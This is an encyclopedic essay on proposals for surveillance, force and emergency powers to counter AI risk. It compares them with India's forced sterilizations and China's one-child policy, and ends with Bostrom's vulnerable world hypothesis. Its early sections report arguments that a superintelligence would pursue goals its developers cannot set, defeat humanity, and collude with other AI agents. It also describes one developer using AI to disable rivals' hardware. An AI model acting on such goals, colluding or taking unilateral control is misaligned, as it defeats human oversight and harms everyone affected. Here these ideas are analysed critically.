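# Proposals for surveillance, force and extraordinary powers in writing on AI risk

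## What an extraordinary measure is and why AI risk seems to call for one

An extraordinary measure is an act or power that people would reject in normal times and that its advocates justify by the size of a threat. Governments have used such measures in wars, in epidemics and against terrorism. Some writers on AI risk now propose them too, including surveillance of whole populations, airstrikes on data centers, a single developer disabling everyone else's hardware, sabotage between rival states, a compulsory worldwide halt to AI training, and emergency powers for a national government. Critics liken these ideas to the coercive population programs that followed the famine forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s.

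Many proposals for governing AI are not extraordinary measures. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers of the largest AI models to report on their training and test results. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) count that rule as normal politics, since drug makers and aircraft manufacturers face similar ones. They think that having a government or international agency register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability would probably go beyond normal politics, because people would first have to accept AI as a security threat.

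### The danger and the machinery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. His later definition, quoted in Hobson and Corry's *Existential security* (2023), covers the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and any permanent, drastic loss of what that life could have become. A world in which everyone survives under an unbreakable tyranny could therefore qualify. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) narrows the subject to humanity, as most writing on AI does, and separates decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a machine, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it can no longer recover. Extraordinary measures mostly address the decisive kind, because accumulative catastrophes have no single cause that anyone could bomb or forbid.

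The machine in the decisive story is a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at almost all mental work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued against building one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, describes how developers make today's systems. Engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, into a repetitive mathematical structure. Over several months, an optimization procedure runs trillions of words through the structure and adjusts the weights. The finished weights determine how the system behaves, but nobody can work out that behavior by reading them the way a programmer reads ordinary code line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted".

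All this adjusting takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and writers on AI call the processing power that performs it "compute". A specialized chip (a GPU) that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 8,000 years, to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which Biden's order required a report. Thirty thousand of these chips, wired together, would need about three months.

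That sum explains why so many of the proposals concern hardware. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Tens of thousands of chips also need a building with heavy cooling and as much electricity as a town, which satellites and power companies can detect. A government that wants to stop a large training run therefore has something to count, inspect or destroy, which it would not have if AI research needed only laptops.

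Control over data centers gives only limited control over AI. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, and anyone who steals the weights can copy them. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. This control is therefore strongest over the largest new projects, and it weakens each year as older capabilities get cheaper.

### The argument behind the proposals

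Measures as different as a treaty and a bombing raid draw on much the same argument:

1. The loss would be total. Everyone dies, or humanity permanently loses control of its future.
2. Nobody could undo it.
3. One careless actor anywhere is enough to cause it.
4. Time is short.
5. Ordinary politics works too slowly to prevent it.
6. Therefore the threat justifies exceptional means.

Yudkowsky and Soares assert the first premise without qualification. If anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, they write, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They argue that training that rewards success produces systems that behave as though they want things, as a chess program behaves as though it wants to win, and that developers cannot choose those goals precisely. In their view, a superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people, and people would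 lose a conflict with it.

Each step has its critics. Kraus points out that the book relies on an analogy with natural selection, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that does nothing for their survival. He objects that evolution had no engineers who could stop the process, test the result and change it. He adds that intelligence is not the same as power, and that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would hinder a hostile system. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes recent versions of the argument that AI systems would seek power, which it describes as one of the two most central arguments for existential risk from AI. Although none of these objections shows that the danger is absent, they do show that total loss is a contested prediction. The call for airstrikes on data centers depends on that prediction more than any other proposal does,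 because someone who would risk a war to enforce a ban has to believe that the alternative is worse.

The second premise is that failure would be irreversible, so no one could learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe, whose defects often appear only after launch, when no one can reach it. They expect a sharp line between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to kill everyone. Kraus finds no clear reason in the book to expect such a sharp line. If capabilities rise gradually, engineers can use each generation to make the next one safer, and the premise is much weaker. Plans for states to sabotage each other's projects depend heavily on this premise, because a government that believed it could recover from a rival's lead would have less reason to wreck the rival's project in advance.

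The arguments for worldwide surveillance and for a worldwide treaty both depend on the third premise. If one laboratory "anywhere on the planet" can cause the catastrophe, then a ban that covers nine countries out of ten has failed. Kraus objects that a superintelligence might emerge into a world with billions of other capable AI agents, some of them working for its human opponents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might collude with one another. As long as only a few organizations can afford the largest training runs, "anyone" means a short list of companies and governments, and inspectors can watch their buildings without watching everybody else. The case for monitoring whole populations gets stronger only as the dangerous work gets cheaper.

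Yudkowsky and Soares give only limited support for the fourth premise. They say that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point" but decline to forecast when. They argue that it might come quickly because company executives openly plan to build it and because AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up. The claim that only months or a few years remain needs support from other sources. Proposals for emergency powers inside one country depend heavily on that claim, since a government with twenty years can pass a law in the usual way.

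On the slowness of ordinary politics, the two writers assert that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus answers that this would take a book of its own to establish, and that job losses, scams or an attack with biological weapons might alarm the public well before a superintelligence exists. The record so far supports both sides. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened an international summit on existential risk from AI. The next year California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at such risks, but the governor vetoed it. Pivotal acts, in which one developer uses a powerful AI to stop all the others, depend most on the premise that politics is too slow, because a developer who expected governments to act in time would have no excuse for acting alone.

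If all five premises are true, some exceptional measure is justified, but the premises don't establish whether that measure should be a treaty, a bombing or something else.

### Claiming an emergency

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of arguments of this kind in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The theory's followers, known as the Copenhagen School, call the process securitization. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains it through the idea of a speech act, an utterance that changes the world by being spoken, such as "I do" at a wedding. A minister who declares that something threatens the nation's survival is describing a danger and also claiming permission to act outside the usual rules.

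The theory sorts public issues into three conditions. Some are not political, because no government deals with them. Others are political: people argue about them, and officials handle them under normal procedures. A securitized issue is handled outside those procedures. Buzan and his coauthors define securitization as "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". An actor claims that something (the "referent object") is in mortal danger, and an audience must accept the claim before emergency measures become legitimate. Until the audience agrees, the actor has made only a "securitizing move". A book that calls for bombing data centers and an essay that calls for global surveillance are both securitizing moves.

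Whether people treat a danger as an emergency evidently depends on more than its size. Critical Legal Thinking notes that traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does. Societies accept the traffic deaths, but they have also accepted mass surveillance, suspended civil rights and long wars in the name of stopping terrorism.

Securitization theory draws attention to the point at which a claim about danger becomes a claim to power, and to the person making it. It doesn't establish whether a given threat is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say explicitly that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal of a threat persuaded people. An astronomer who announced that an asteroid was on course for Earth would be making a securitizing move, even though the existential threat was real.

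Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to twenty-five American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. They coded the words in each text and distinguished threat language, which names an enemy and justifies exceptional action, from risk language, which describes conditions that might lead to harm and favors precaution and regulation. Biden's order mostly used risk language, with "regulation" making up 20.3 percent of its coded terms and "militarization" 1.6 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, "regulation" made up 3.3 percent and "militarization" 10.7 percent, and the report referred to China 696 times. These counts measure only vocabulary, and twenty-five chosen texts cannot represent the whole American debate.

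The technical organizations mostly wrote about a danger to all of humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI as threat language. That seems a broad use of the term, because the statement calls for governments to make the risk a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but names no emergency measure.

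They also find, more troublingly, that a declared emergency can support opposite policies. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence faster. If people who want a halt persuade a government that national survival depends on AI, the government may race to build it instead. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, likewise describes how their rhetoric about AI threats converges while their practice diverges, because each responds to the threat through its own institutions.

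### When the stakes have no limit

The damage an ordinary emergency could do limits the harm people would accept to prevent it. Nobody would burn down two cities to save one from a flood. Existential risk seems to remove that limit. This alarmed the philosopher Émile Torres, who had once published a book defending longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of the present. In *Against longtermism*, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

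*The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021), also by Torres, gives the fullest version of the arithmetic behind that charge. It cites a calculation by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. If 10¹⁴ people have yet to live, lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, saves 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶ lives in expectation. By this reasoning, such a small reduction is worth as much as rescuing a million living people, and with a larger estimate of the future population it would outweigh rescuing a billion. Torres concluded that longtermism contains all the ingredients for a genocidal catastrophe, and warned that people who believe the stakes are so high may use "extraordinary means" against anyone in their way. The warning was about the treatment of the movement's critics, not airstrikes or surveillance, though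 the same logic applies to them.

Defenders of longtermism answered that Torres had quoted selectively. For instance, Bostrom's line that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four begins with "for standard utilitarians", so it describes what follows from one moral theory. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres rejected one such defense as wrong about almost everything and noted that its author worked at the institute Bostrom ran.

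Another reply is that large stakes do not make a measure effective. Let *V* be the value that a catastrophe would destroy, *p* its probability if nobody acts, and *q* its probability once the measure is in place. The expected benefit, before subtracting the harm the measure itself does, is *V* × (*p* − *q*). If the measure changes nothing, the benefit is zero however large *V* may be. If it backfires, for example because sabotage starts a war or drives research into secret laboratories, *q* exceeds *p* and a larger *V* makes the result worse. High stakes are therefore a reason to demand better evidence that a measure works. Estimating *p* and *q* is a separate difficulty.

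This answers the careless version of the argument, but someone who is sure that *q* is a little lower than *p* can still multiply the difference by an enormous *V* and justify almost anything. A limit has to come from outside the calculation. Rita Floyd, in *The Morality of Security*, looks for one in the just war tradition, which has developed tests for when killing in war is permissible, such as just cause, right intention and proportionality. She proposes comparable tests for securitization. She accepts that leaving normal politics is sometimes right, and lists the harms it tends to bring: lost civil liberties, wider police powers, suspicion of whole groups, lethal force, and less democratic control, since elected bodies no longer decide the issue.

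### Five questions for every proposal

If a great threat cannot by itself justify a measure, the justification also depends on who decides, who is constrained, whether they can refuse, what evidence triggers the measure, and how it ends.

The first question is about legitimacy, the right to decide and enforce. Advocates of extraordinary measures usually speak for humanity, which has no government. Hobson and Corry warn that "existential security" could in practice mean the habits of a global security elite that works within the existing hierarchy of states and presents its own interests as everyone's. A treaty body, a president and the staff of one AI company would all claim to be saving eight billion people, but those people could hold some of them to account much more than others.

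Measures also differ in how many people they affect. An inspection rule might bind a few dozen owners of large data centers, whereas mass surveillance affects everybody, including people who have never used a computer. Errors can harm still more people. Floyd gives the example of Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician whom armed police in London shot dead in 2005 because they mistook him for a terrorist. Another difference is whether the people affected can refuse. They might consent individually, through elections or through a treaty their state signs. People who live near a data center that another country bombs have not consented in any of these ways.

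The evidence that triggers an extraordinary measure can be an observed fact, such as an undeclared building full of chips, or a forecast. Hobson and Corry connect this to the difference between a threat and a risk. A threat is imminent and has a visible path to harm, while a risk is a set of conditions under which harm could arise, and may be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers developed in response to threats. If governments use them against risks, almost any activity can become a target, because almost anything can be a condition for some future harm.

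The same distinction makes the last question hard. A war ends when one side surrenders, but the knowledge of how to train AI systems will not go away, and a government that took special powers to contain it could always say the danger remained. Floyd observes that the security laws passed after the September 2001 attacks impinged on civil liberties, and that there was still no end in sight in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the scale of American and British surveillance.

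## Population control from famine forecasts to forced sterilization

People who object to extraordinary measures against AI often point to those that governments once took against population growth. In the 1960s and 1970s, many scientists expected famines to kill hundreds of millions of people. India sterilized more than ten million people in the two years from April 1975, many of them against their will, and in 1980 China told most couples to have only one child. The objectors hold that the forecasts led to the abuses, but both governments had other reasons for wanting fewer births, and India had begun acting on them long before the best-known forecasts appeared.

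### The forecast and the proposals

The fear of overpopulation goes back at least to the English economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that people would outgrow their food supply until famine or war reduced their numbers. Its most famous modern statement was *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich. David Brower, head of the American conservation group the Sierra Club, wanted a book in time to influence that year's presidential election. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Ehrlich and his wife Anne wrote the first draft in about three weeks from his lecture notes.

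Ehrlich began the book with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve. The Conversation's *A long fuse* puts the book's sales at more than two million copies. Ehrlich appeared over twenty times on *The Tonight Show*, an American television program, and became the first president of Zero Population Growth, an advocacy group in Washington.

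Ehrlich wanted tax penalties for large families and an end to foreign aid for poor countries that failed to slow their population growth, according to The Breakthrough Institute's *The Cruelty Is the Point*, a hostile essay from the week of his death. He also discussed a proposal for "sterilizing all Indian males with three or more children" and wrote that the United States should have pressed the Indian government to adopt it. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb* quotes the rest of the passage, in which he offered American "helicopters, vehicles, and surgical instruments" and wrote, "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause."

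Another biologist, Garrett Hardin, made a more general case for coercion in "The Tragedy of the Commons", which the journal *Science* published in December 1968. He imagined herders who share a pasture. Suppose an extra animal brings its owner a gain of 1 but does 3 worth of damage to the grass, and thirty herders share that loss equally. The owner gains 1 and loses only 0.1, so he adds the animal, although the group loses 2 overall. Every other herder reasons the same way, and together they ruin the pasture.

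Hardin thought that parents in a welfare state were in the herders' position, since other people paid part of the cost of each child. He argued that appeals to conscience would fail because the people who ignored them would have more children than the people who listened. He proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", which he compared to taxes and parking fines.

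Hardin's formula required most of the people under a rule to agree to it first. Ehrlich's proposal had no such safeguard, since he wanted one government to push another into sterilizing men who had no say. But a majority can still vote to burden a minority, and Hardin was willing to tolerate a good deal of unfairness. In the same essay, he wrote of private property and inheritance that "injustice is preferable to total ruin".

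### India's program before the Emergency

India's leaders had by then worried about the country's birth rate for decades. The historian Gyan Prakash, in *The Emergency Package*, traces this worry to the 1930s, when Indian economists began to argue that fewer births would reduce poverty. Caste prejudice also played a part. In 1940 a planning committee of the Congress party, under Jawaharlal Nehru, warned of the "gradual predominance of inferior social strata". After independence Nehru's government included population control in its First Five-Year Plan, and in 1956 set up a Central Family Planning Board.

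American donors encouraged this. Douglas Ensminger, who ran the Ford Foundation's office in Delhi, had to win over a health minister who shared Mahatma Gandhi's disapproval of contraception. In 1955 he offered her two American experts. John D. Rockefeller III had agreed to pay for them personally, so they would not seem to represent a foundation. Ten years later a staff member of the Population Council, which Rockefeller had founded, reported hearing from several Indians that their government did whatever the Ford Foundation told it to about family planning. President Lyndon Johnson also raised family planning in 1966, when the new prime minister, Indira Gandhi, came to Washington to discuss food aid. No record of their conversations exists, but Prakash concludes that the Americans used the aid as leverage.

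That same year, the government began paying the states 11 rupees for every contraceptive coil fitted, 30 for every vasectomy and 40 for every sterilization of a woman. The states divided the money among patients, staff and "motivators" who brought the patients in. More people sought the payments as hunger grew. In Bihar, 100,000 people came forward during the famine of 1966–67 and 200,000 the year after. Most of the second group chose sterilization, which paid more.

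Prakash agrees with the historian Marika Vicziany that this was already coercion. Destitute people accepted surgery because they needed the money, and the motivators were often local magnates whom a poor family could hardly defy. The argument stretches the word "coercion" somewhat, since a payment, unlike a police raid, can be refused. But it explains why most of the patients were poor and low-caste people.

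States soon added penalties to the payments. Kerala and Mysore stopped maternity leave for state employees with three or more children, and Maharashtra proposed denying such families medical treatment. Asoka Mehta, the planning minister, described the program as a war and said that "as in all wars, we cannot be choosy, some will get hurt". In 1967 Gandhi gave the health ministry to the demographer Sripati Chandrasekhar, who wanted to make sterilization compulsory for every man with more than three children, but the cabinet refused. In 1970 a Ford Foundation report raised compulsory sterilization again and suggested that "the urgency of the problem may well warrant action along these lines".

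Officials turned instead to mass vasectomy camps, with mobile field hospitals and a target for each district. The number of men sterilized rose from 1.3 million in 1970–71 to 3.1 million in 1972–73, then fell when the 1973 oil crisis strained the budget. By the spring of 1975, India had targets, camps and penalties, as well as a plan for compulsion that the cabinet had rejected.

### The Emergency of 1975–77

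Gandhi's government declared an emergency on 25 June 1975 for reasons unrelated to food or births. Two weeks earlier a court had found her guilty of breaking election law and voided her seat in parliament. Under the new powers police jailed opposition leaders, censors controlled the newspapers, and prisoners lost the right to challenge their detention in court. Officials could now force people into sterilization camps with little risk of being challenged by judges, reporters or rival parties.

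*Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014) uses the archive of the Shah Commission, which investigated the Emergency after it ended, to explain why family planning became so important. Gandhi had made eradicating poverty a central aim of the Emergency, and the government already treated slower population growth as a condition of economic development, so sterilization looked like a technical fix. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, pushed the program hard. He also had whole neighborhoods of Delhi bulldozed, according to *Birth Control*, The New York Sun's review of *Fatal Misconception*, Matthew Connelly's history of the population control movement.

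In April 1976 India's health minister, Karan Singh, announced a national population policy. It tied part of each state's central government funding to the state's family planning results and let states make sterilization compulsory. Maharashtra's legislature passed a bill to do so, but it never came into force. Most of the coercion happened without a law requiring anyone to be sterilized.

The sterilization campaign worked through quotas. India's central government set a target for each state, states divided their targets among districts, and districts assigned quotas to individual teachers, clerks, policemen and health workers. In Uttar Pradesh, the state's most senior civil servant telegraphed his subordinates that anyone who missed the monthly target would lose his salary and face suspension. Schoolteachers who had to bring in several patients to get paid looked for people who could not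 refuse them.

Officials also withheld benefits. Connelly found that in various places people had to show a sterilization certificate to get land, irrigation water, electricity, a ration card, medical care, a promotion or a license to pull a rickshaw. In Delhi, the anthropologist Emma Tarlo interviewed people whose homes the authorities had demolished. They could get a new plot by being sterilized or by paying someone else to be sterilized, so a trade in certificates developed and the burden shifted to the poorest. The usual estimates are that the clearances displaced about 700,000 people in Delhi and that doctors there sterilized about 161,000.

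One night in November 1976, police surrounded Uttawar, a mostly Muslim village in Haryana, ordered the men out by loudspeaker and drove several hundred away. Doctors then sterilized many of them. At Turkman Gate in Old Delhi, police opened fire when residents protested against demolition and sterilization.

Published figures for the number of victims differ mainly because they cover different groups and periods. The Washington Examiner gives an estimate of 6 million men in a single year, which fits the official count of about 6.2 million vasectomies in 1976–77. The Shah Commission's total for that year, which includes operations on women, was about 8.1 million, nearly twice the official target of 4.3 million. The commission counted another 2.6 million for the year before. It also recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations and 548 complaints that doctors had sterilized unmarried people.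 The men came mostly from the poor and the lower castes, along with Muslims, slum dwellers and junior public employees. The records don't show whether a man wanted no more children or needed a ration card, so nobody knows how many of them acted against their will.

Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost. Her party suffered its worst defeats in the northern states where the drive had been harshest. The following year, the number of sterilizations fell below one million. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* blames the quotas and poor medical oversight for a lasting stigma around family planning.

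The campaign also did very little about hunger. India's population grew by 135 million, from 548 million in 1971 to 683 million in 1981. If each of the 10.7 million operations prevented two births, a generous estimate because many of the men already had all the children they wanted, the total would be about 21 million births. That is less than a sixth of the decade's growth, and most of those births would have come in later years. Sterilization in 1976 could not have averted a famine in the 1970s even if one had been coming. New varieties of wheat and rice, with irrigation and fertilizer, fed the country by letting farmers grow three times as much wheat and twice as much rice on the same land.

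### China's one-child policy

In China, a forecast influenced the decision much more directly. It was made by Song Jian, a missile scientist trained in Moscow who specialized in cybernetics, the study of how to control machines and other systems. The UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. In the late 1970s, China's new leader, Deng Xiaoping, asked the country's defense scientists to help with civilian problems, and Song took up population. He adapted the work of the Club of Rome, an international group whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* warned, based on computer simulations, that growth would end in collapse.

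A population projection starts with the number of people of each age. For each future year, the modeler subtracts the expected deaths, makes the survivors one year older and adds the expected births. The method is sound, but over a century the result depends almost entirely on how many children the modeler assumes each woman will have. An average of about 2.1 keeps a population steady in the long run. If the average is three, each generation is about 1.43 times as large as the last (3 ÷ 2.1), and after four generations, roughly a hundred years, the population is about 4.2 times as large (1.43⁴).

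In one scenario from Song's team, in which women had three children each, China's population grew from nearly a billion to more than four billion by 2080. There was little reason to expect the birth rate to stay at that level for a century, because it had fallen from nearly six children per woman to fewer than three during the 1970s, under an earlier campaign that was also heavy-handed. The team also calculated an ideal population of 650 to 700 million. Getting down to that number within a hundred years required close to one child per couple, but the engineers had chosen that target.

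The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003) that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, and that the American press was wrong to treat it as simply the product of a repressive communist regime. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she says that Song altered the Club of Rome's work "boldly and arbitrarily" and persuaded the leadership that one child for all was the only way out. Law & Liberty adds that other advisers gave different advice but lost to a small group of aerospace engineers who knew nothing about population studies. The engineers had prestige from their weapons work, and they offered numbers when the leadership wanted its decisions to be scientific.

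Local officials enforced China's one-child policy by fining couples, dismissing them from their jobs and making women have contraceptive coils fitted. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilizations and 14 million abortions. The government allowed many rural couples a second child from the mid-1980s but kept the basic rule until 2016. The Breakthrough Institute cites an estimate of 20 million "missing girls", mainly due to sex-selective abortion and infanticide.

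### How much the forecasts caused

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and the argument about his responsibility started again. HotNews.ro's *Paul Ehrlich, cercetătorul care a speriat planeta cu cartea sa explozivă*, a Romanian roundup of the American coverage, reported that the liberal *Los Angeles Times* and the conservative *National Review* agreed he had been wrong about everything. The Conversation described his warnings as exaggerated but plausible at the time. In December the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute to him, which drew fresh attacks. Bolt (2026) reported on the tribute for the conservative site Townhall in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*. Two days later Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that a journal that calls him a "visionary" should explain that his vision included forced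 sterilization.

Some critics overstate Ehrlich's influence. The Washington Examiner traces India's program to a chapter of *The Population Bomb*, but the program was sixteen years old when the book came out. The proposal to sterilize fathers of three, which Ehrlich endorsed in the book, came from the Indian minister Chandrasekhar, and the Indian cabinet had already rejected it. The Breakthrough Institute says that Ehrlich inspired China's one-child policy, but Greenhalgh's work connects Song to the Club of Rome, which makes Ehrlich's influence indirect at most. None of this excuses Ehrlich for recommending compulsion in print, but his recommendation probably did little to change Indian or Chinese policy.

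Forecasts by other people mattered more, and in India many of them concerned poverty rather than famine. In 1958 the economists Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover projected that halving India's birth rate would make average incomes about 40 percent higher after thirty years than they would otherwise be. Such calculations gave ministers and donors a respectable reason to set targets. Donors remained supportive even during the Emergency. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, visited in November 1976 and praised the government for finally dealing with its population problem.

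Alarm also made harsh measures sound responsible, as in Mehta's talk of war and the Ford Foundation's appeal to urgency. But alarm was at least as great in 1967, during a famine, when the cabinet rejected Chandrasekhar's proposal. In 1976 coercion was far worse, even though harvests had improved. By then the government had jailed its opponents and censored the press, which explains the difference better than any forecast does.

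### The comparison with AI

The best-known attempt to apply this history to AI is *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), an essay from Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past panics over new technology. It appeared in the same week as a *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, enforced by airstrikes if necessary. Human Progress (2023), a website that collects evidence of improving living standards, republished the essay.

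The essay makes two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is that Yudkowsky will prove as wrong as Ehrlich, since both men confidently predicted mass death and neither would name a date by which he would admit error. That is weak evidence about AI. Ehrlich was wrong because farmers raised their yields, which has no bearing on whether engineers can control a superintelligence. His record is a fair reason to ask confident forecasters for more proof, but not to conclude that they are wrong.

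The other argument is about how governments respond to warnings. According to the essay, "an agonizing number of well-intentioned, logical people" take Yudkowsky seriously, and a comparable number once adopted Ehrlich's ideas, as did the governments of the world's two most populous countries. Forced sterilization and the one-child policy followed, with support from institutions such as the World Bank. The testable form of this argument is that when sincere and intelligent people convince a government that catastrophe is near, the government commits abuses it would not otherwise have committed.

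China fits the claim fairly well. Song seems to have believed his numbers, the leadership acted on them, and the resulting rule was stricter than the campaign it replaced. India fits less well, because its officials had several motives and coercion grew most after the courts and newspapers had lost their power to object. Countries that shared the alarm but did not use force are evidence against the simple form of the claim. Ehrlich's book sold millions of copies in the United States, which never limited family size by law. Thailand's government began a national family planning program in 1970 and relied mainly on persuasion and free contraceptives. The country's birth rate fell by more than half within twenty years.

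These cases are consistent with a narrower claim: a government can use sincere alarm to justify abuse, and is likely to do so if it already has the means of coercion and nobody can stop it. For AI measures, it therefore matters whether courts, legislatures and the press could still overrule the people in charge. The essay doesn't address this. It condemns a six-month pause in training, which the signatories of an open letter merely requested, in almost the same terms as bombing a data center.

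## Worldwide surveillance and the vulnerable world hypothesis

India and China relied on officials, quotas and certificates to control one part of people's lives. A government could control much more if it used cameras and software to watch everybody all the time. Bostrom makes the best-known argument for building such a system in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he circulated in 2018 and published in *Global Policy* in 2019. The paper is mostly about weapons and biology rather than AI, and he stops short of recommending the system.

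### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares inventing things to pulling balls out of an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

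Bostrom's main illustration is a piece of alternative history called "easy nukes", in which he asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind both reactors and bombs, in September 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. The energy is cheap by comparison. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) estimates that a one-kiloton explosion's worth would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity.

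Szilard would have tried to keep the discovery secret. But he could have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, and each explanation would have spread the secret. If 1,000 physicists eventually knew and each had a one in 200 chance of giving it away, the chance that all of them kept quiet would be 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. The government could have closed the physics departments, but the students it threw out would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently.

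After a few cities had been destroyed, governments would have had the political support to confiscate glass and batteries. In his optimistic scenario, Bostrom imagines on-the-spot executions for possession, large rewards for informants, police raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has declined so far that nobody can build a bomb.

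### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version has two conditions. If technology keeps developing, and if civilization has not moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition", humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make civilization's devastation extremely likely. The default condition is his name for the present world order, and he defines it by three features:

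- **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even by doing something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited capacity for global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
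- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few "the apocalyptic residual".

"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today), or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could survive a loss on that scale and recover, so the hypothesis covers more than existential catastrophes. Bostrom chose this threshold because he thinks people who distrust government surveillance would still accept much more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions.

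Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question. He does not claim to have shown that it is true, but he says nobody should be at all confident that it is false.

### Which dangers call for policing

Bostrom sorts possible black balls by the way they would lead to disaster. The remedies differ, and only some of them involve watching individuals.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would stabilize the world |
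|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing, plus global governance to make reluctant states adopt it |
| 2a | Powerful states or organizations gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | "Safe first strike": a nuclear power that attacks first can escape retaliation | Global governance |
| 2b | Vast numbers of people each profit from a slightly harmful act | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | Global governance, with ordinary enforcement of most rules |
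| 0 | A technology that looks safe has a hidden danger | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter | More caution by the first users, and some way to restrain those who follow |

Whether a technology belongs to Type 1 depends on both how easy success is and how much damage one success would do. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but if they could make a germ that kills billions in that time, a single success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization.

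Type 0 accidents are plausible because experts sometimes make large errors about new technology. Before the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, and the actual yield was 15 megatons. Surveillance could not have helped, because nobody involved meant any harm.

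Global governance matters even for dangers that call mainly for policing. If one person anywhere could start a pandemic that kills billions, every state would have to watch its citizens, including states whose constitutions protect privacy. Bostrom writes that a country that refused because it valued personal freedom too highly would be a "delinquent member of the international community". He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Such a country could end up under surveillance even if its voters rejected it.

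### A tag around every neck

Bostrom describes what intensive policing might look like in a passage headed "High-tech Panopticon". The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could see any inmate at any moment. In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, which AI software interprets in real time to classify the wearer's activity, hand movements and nearby objects.

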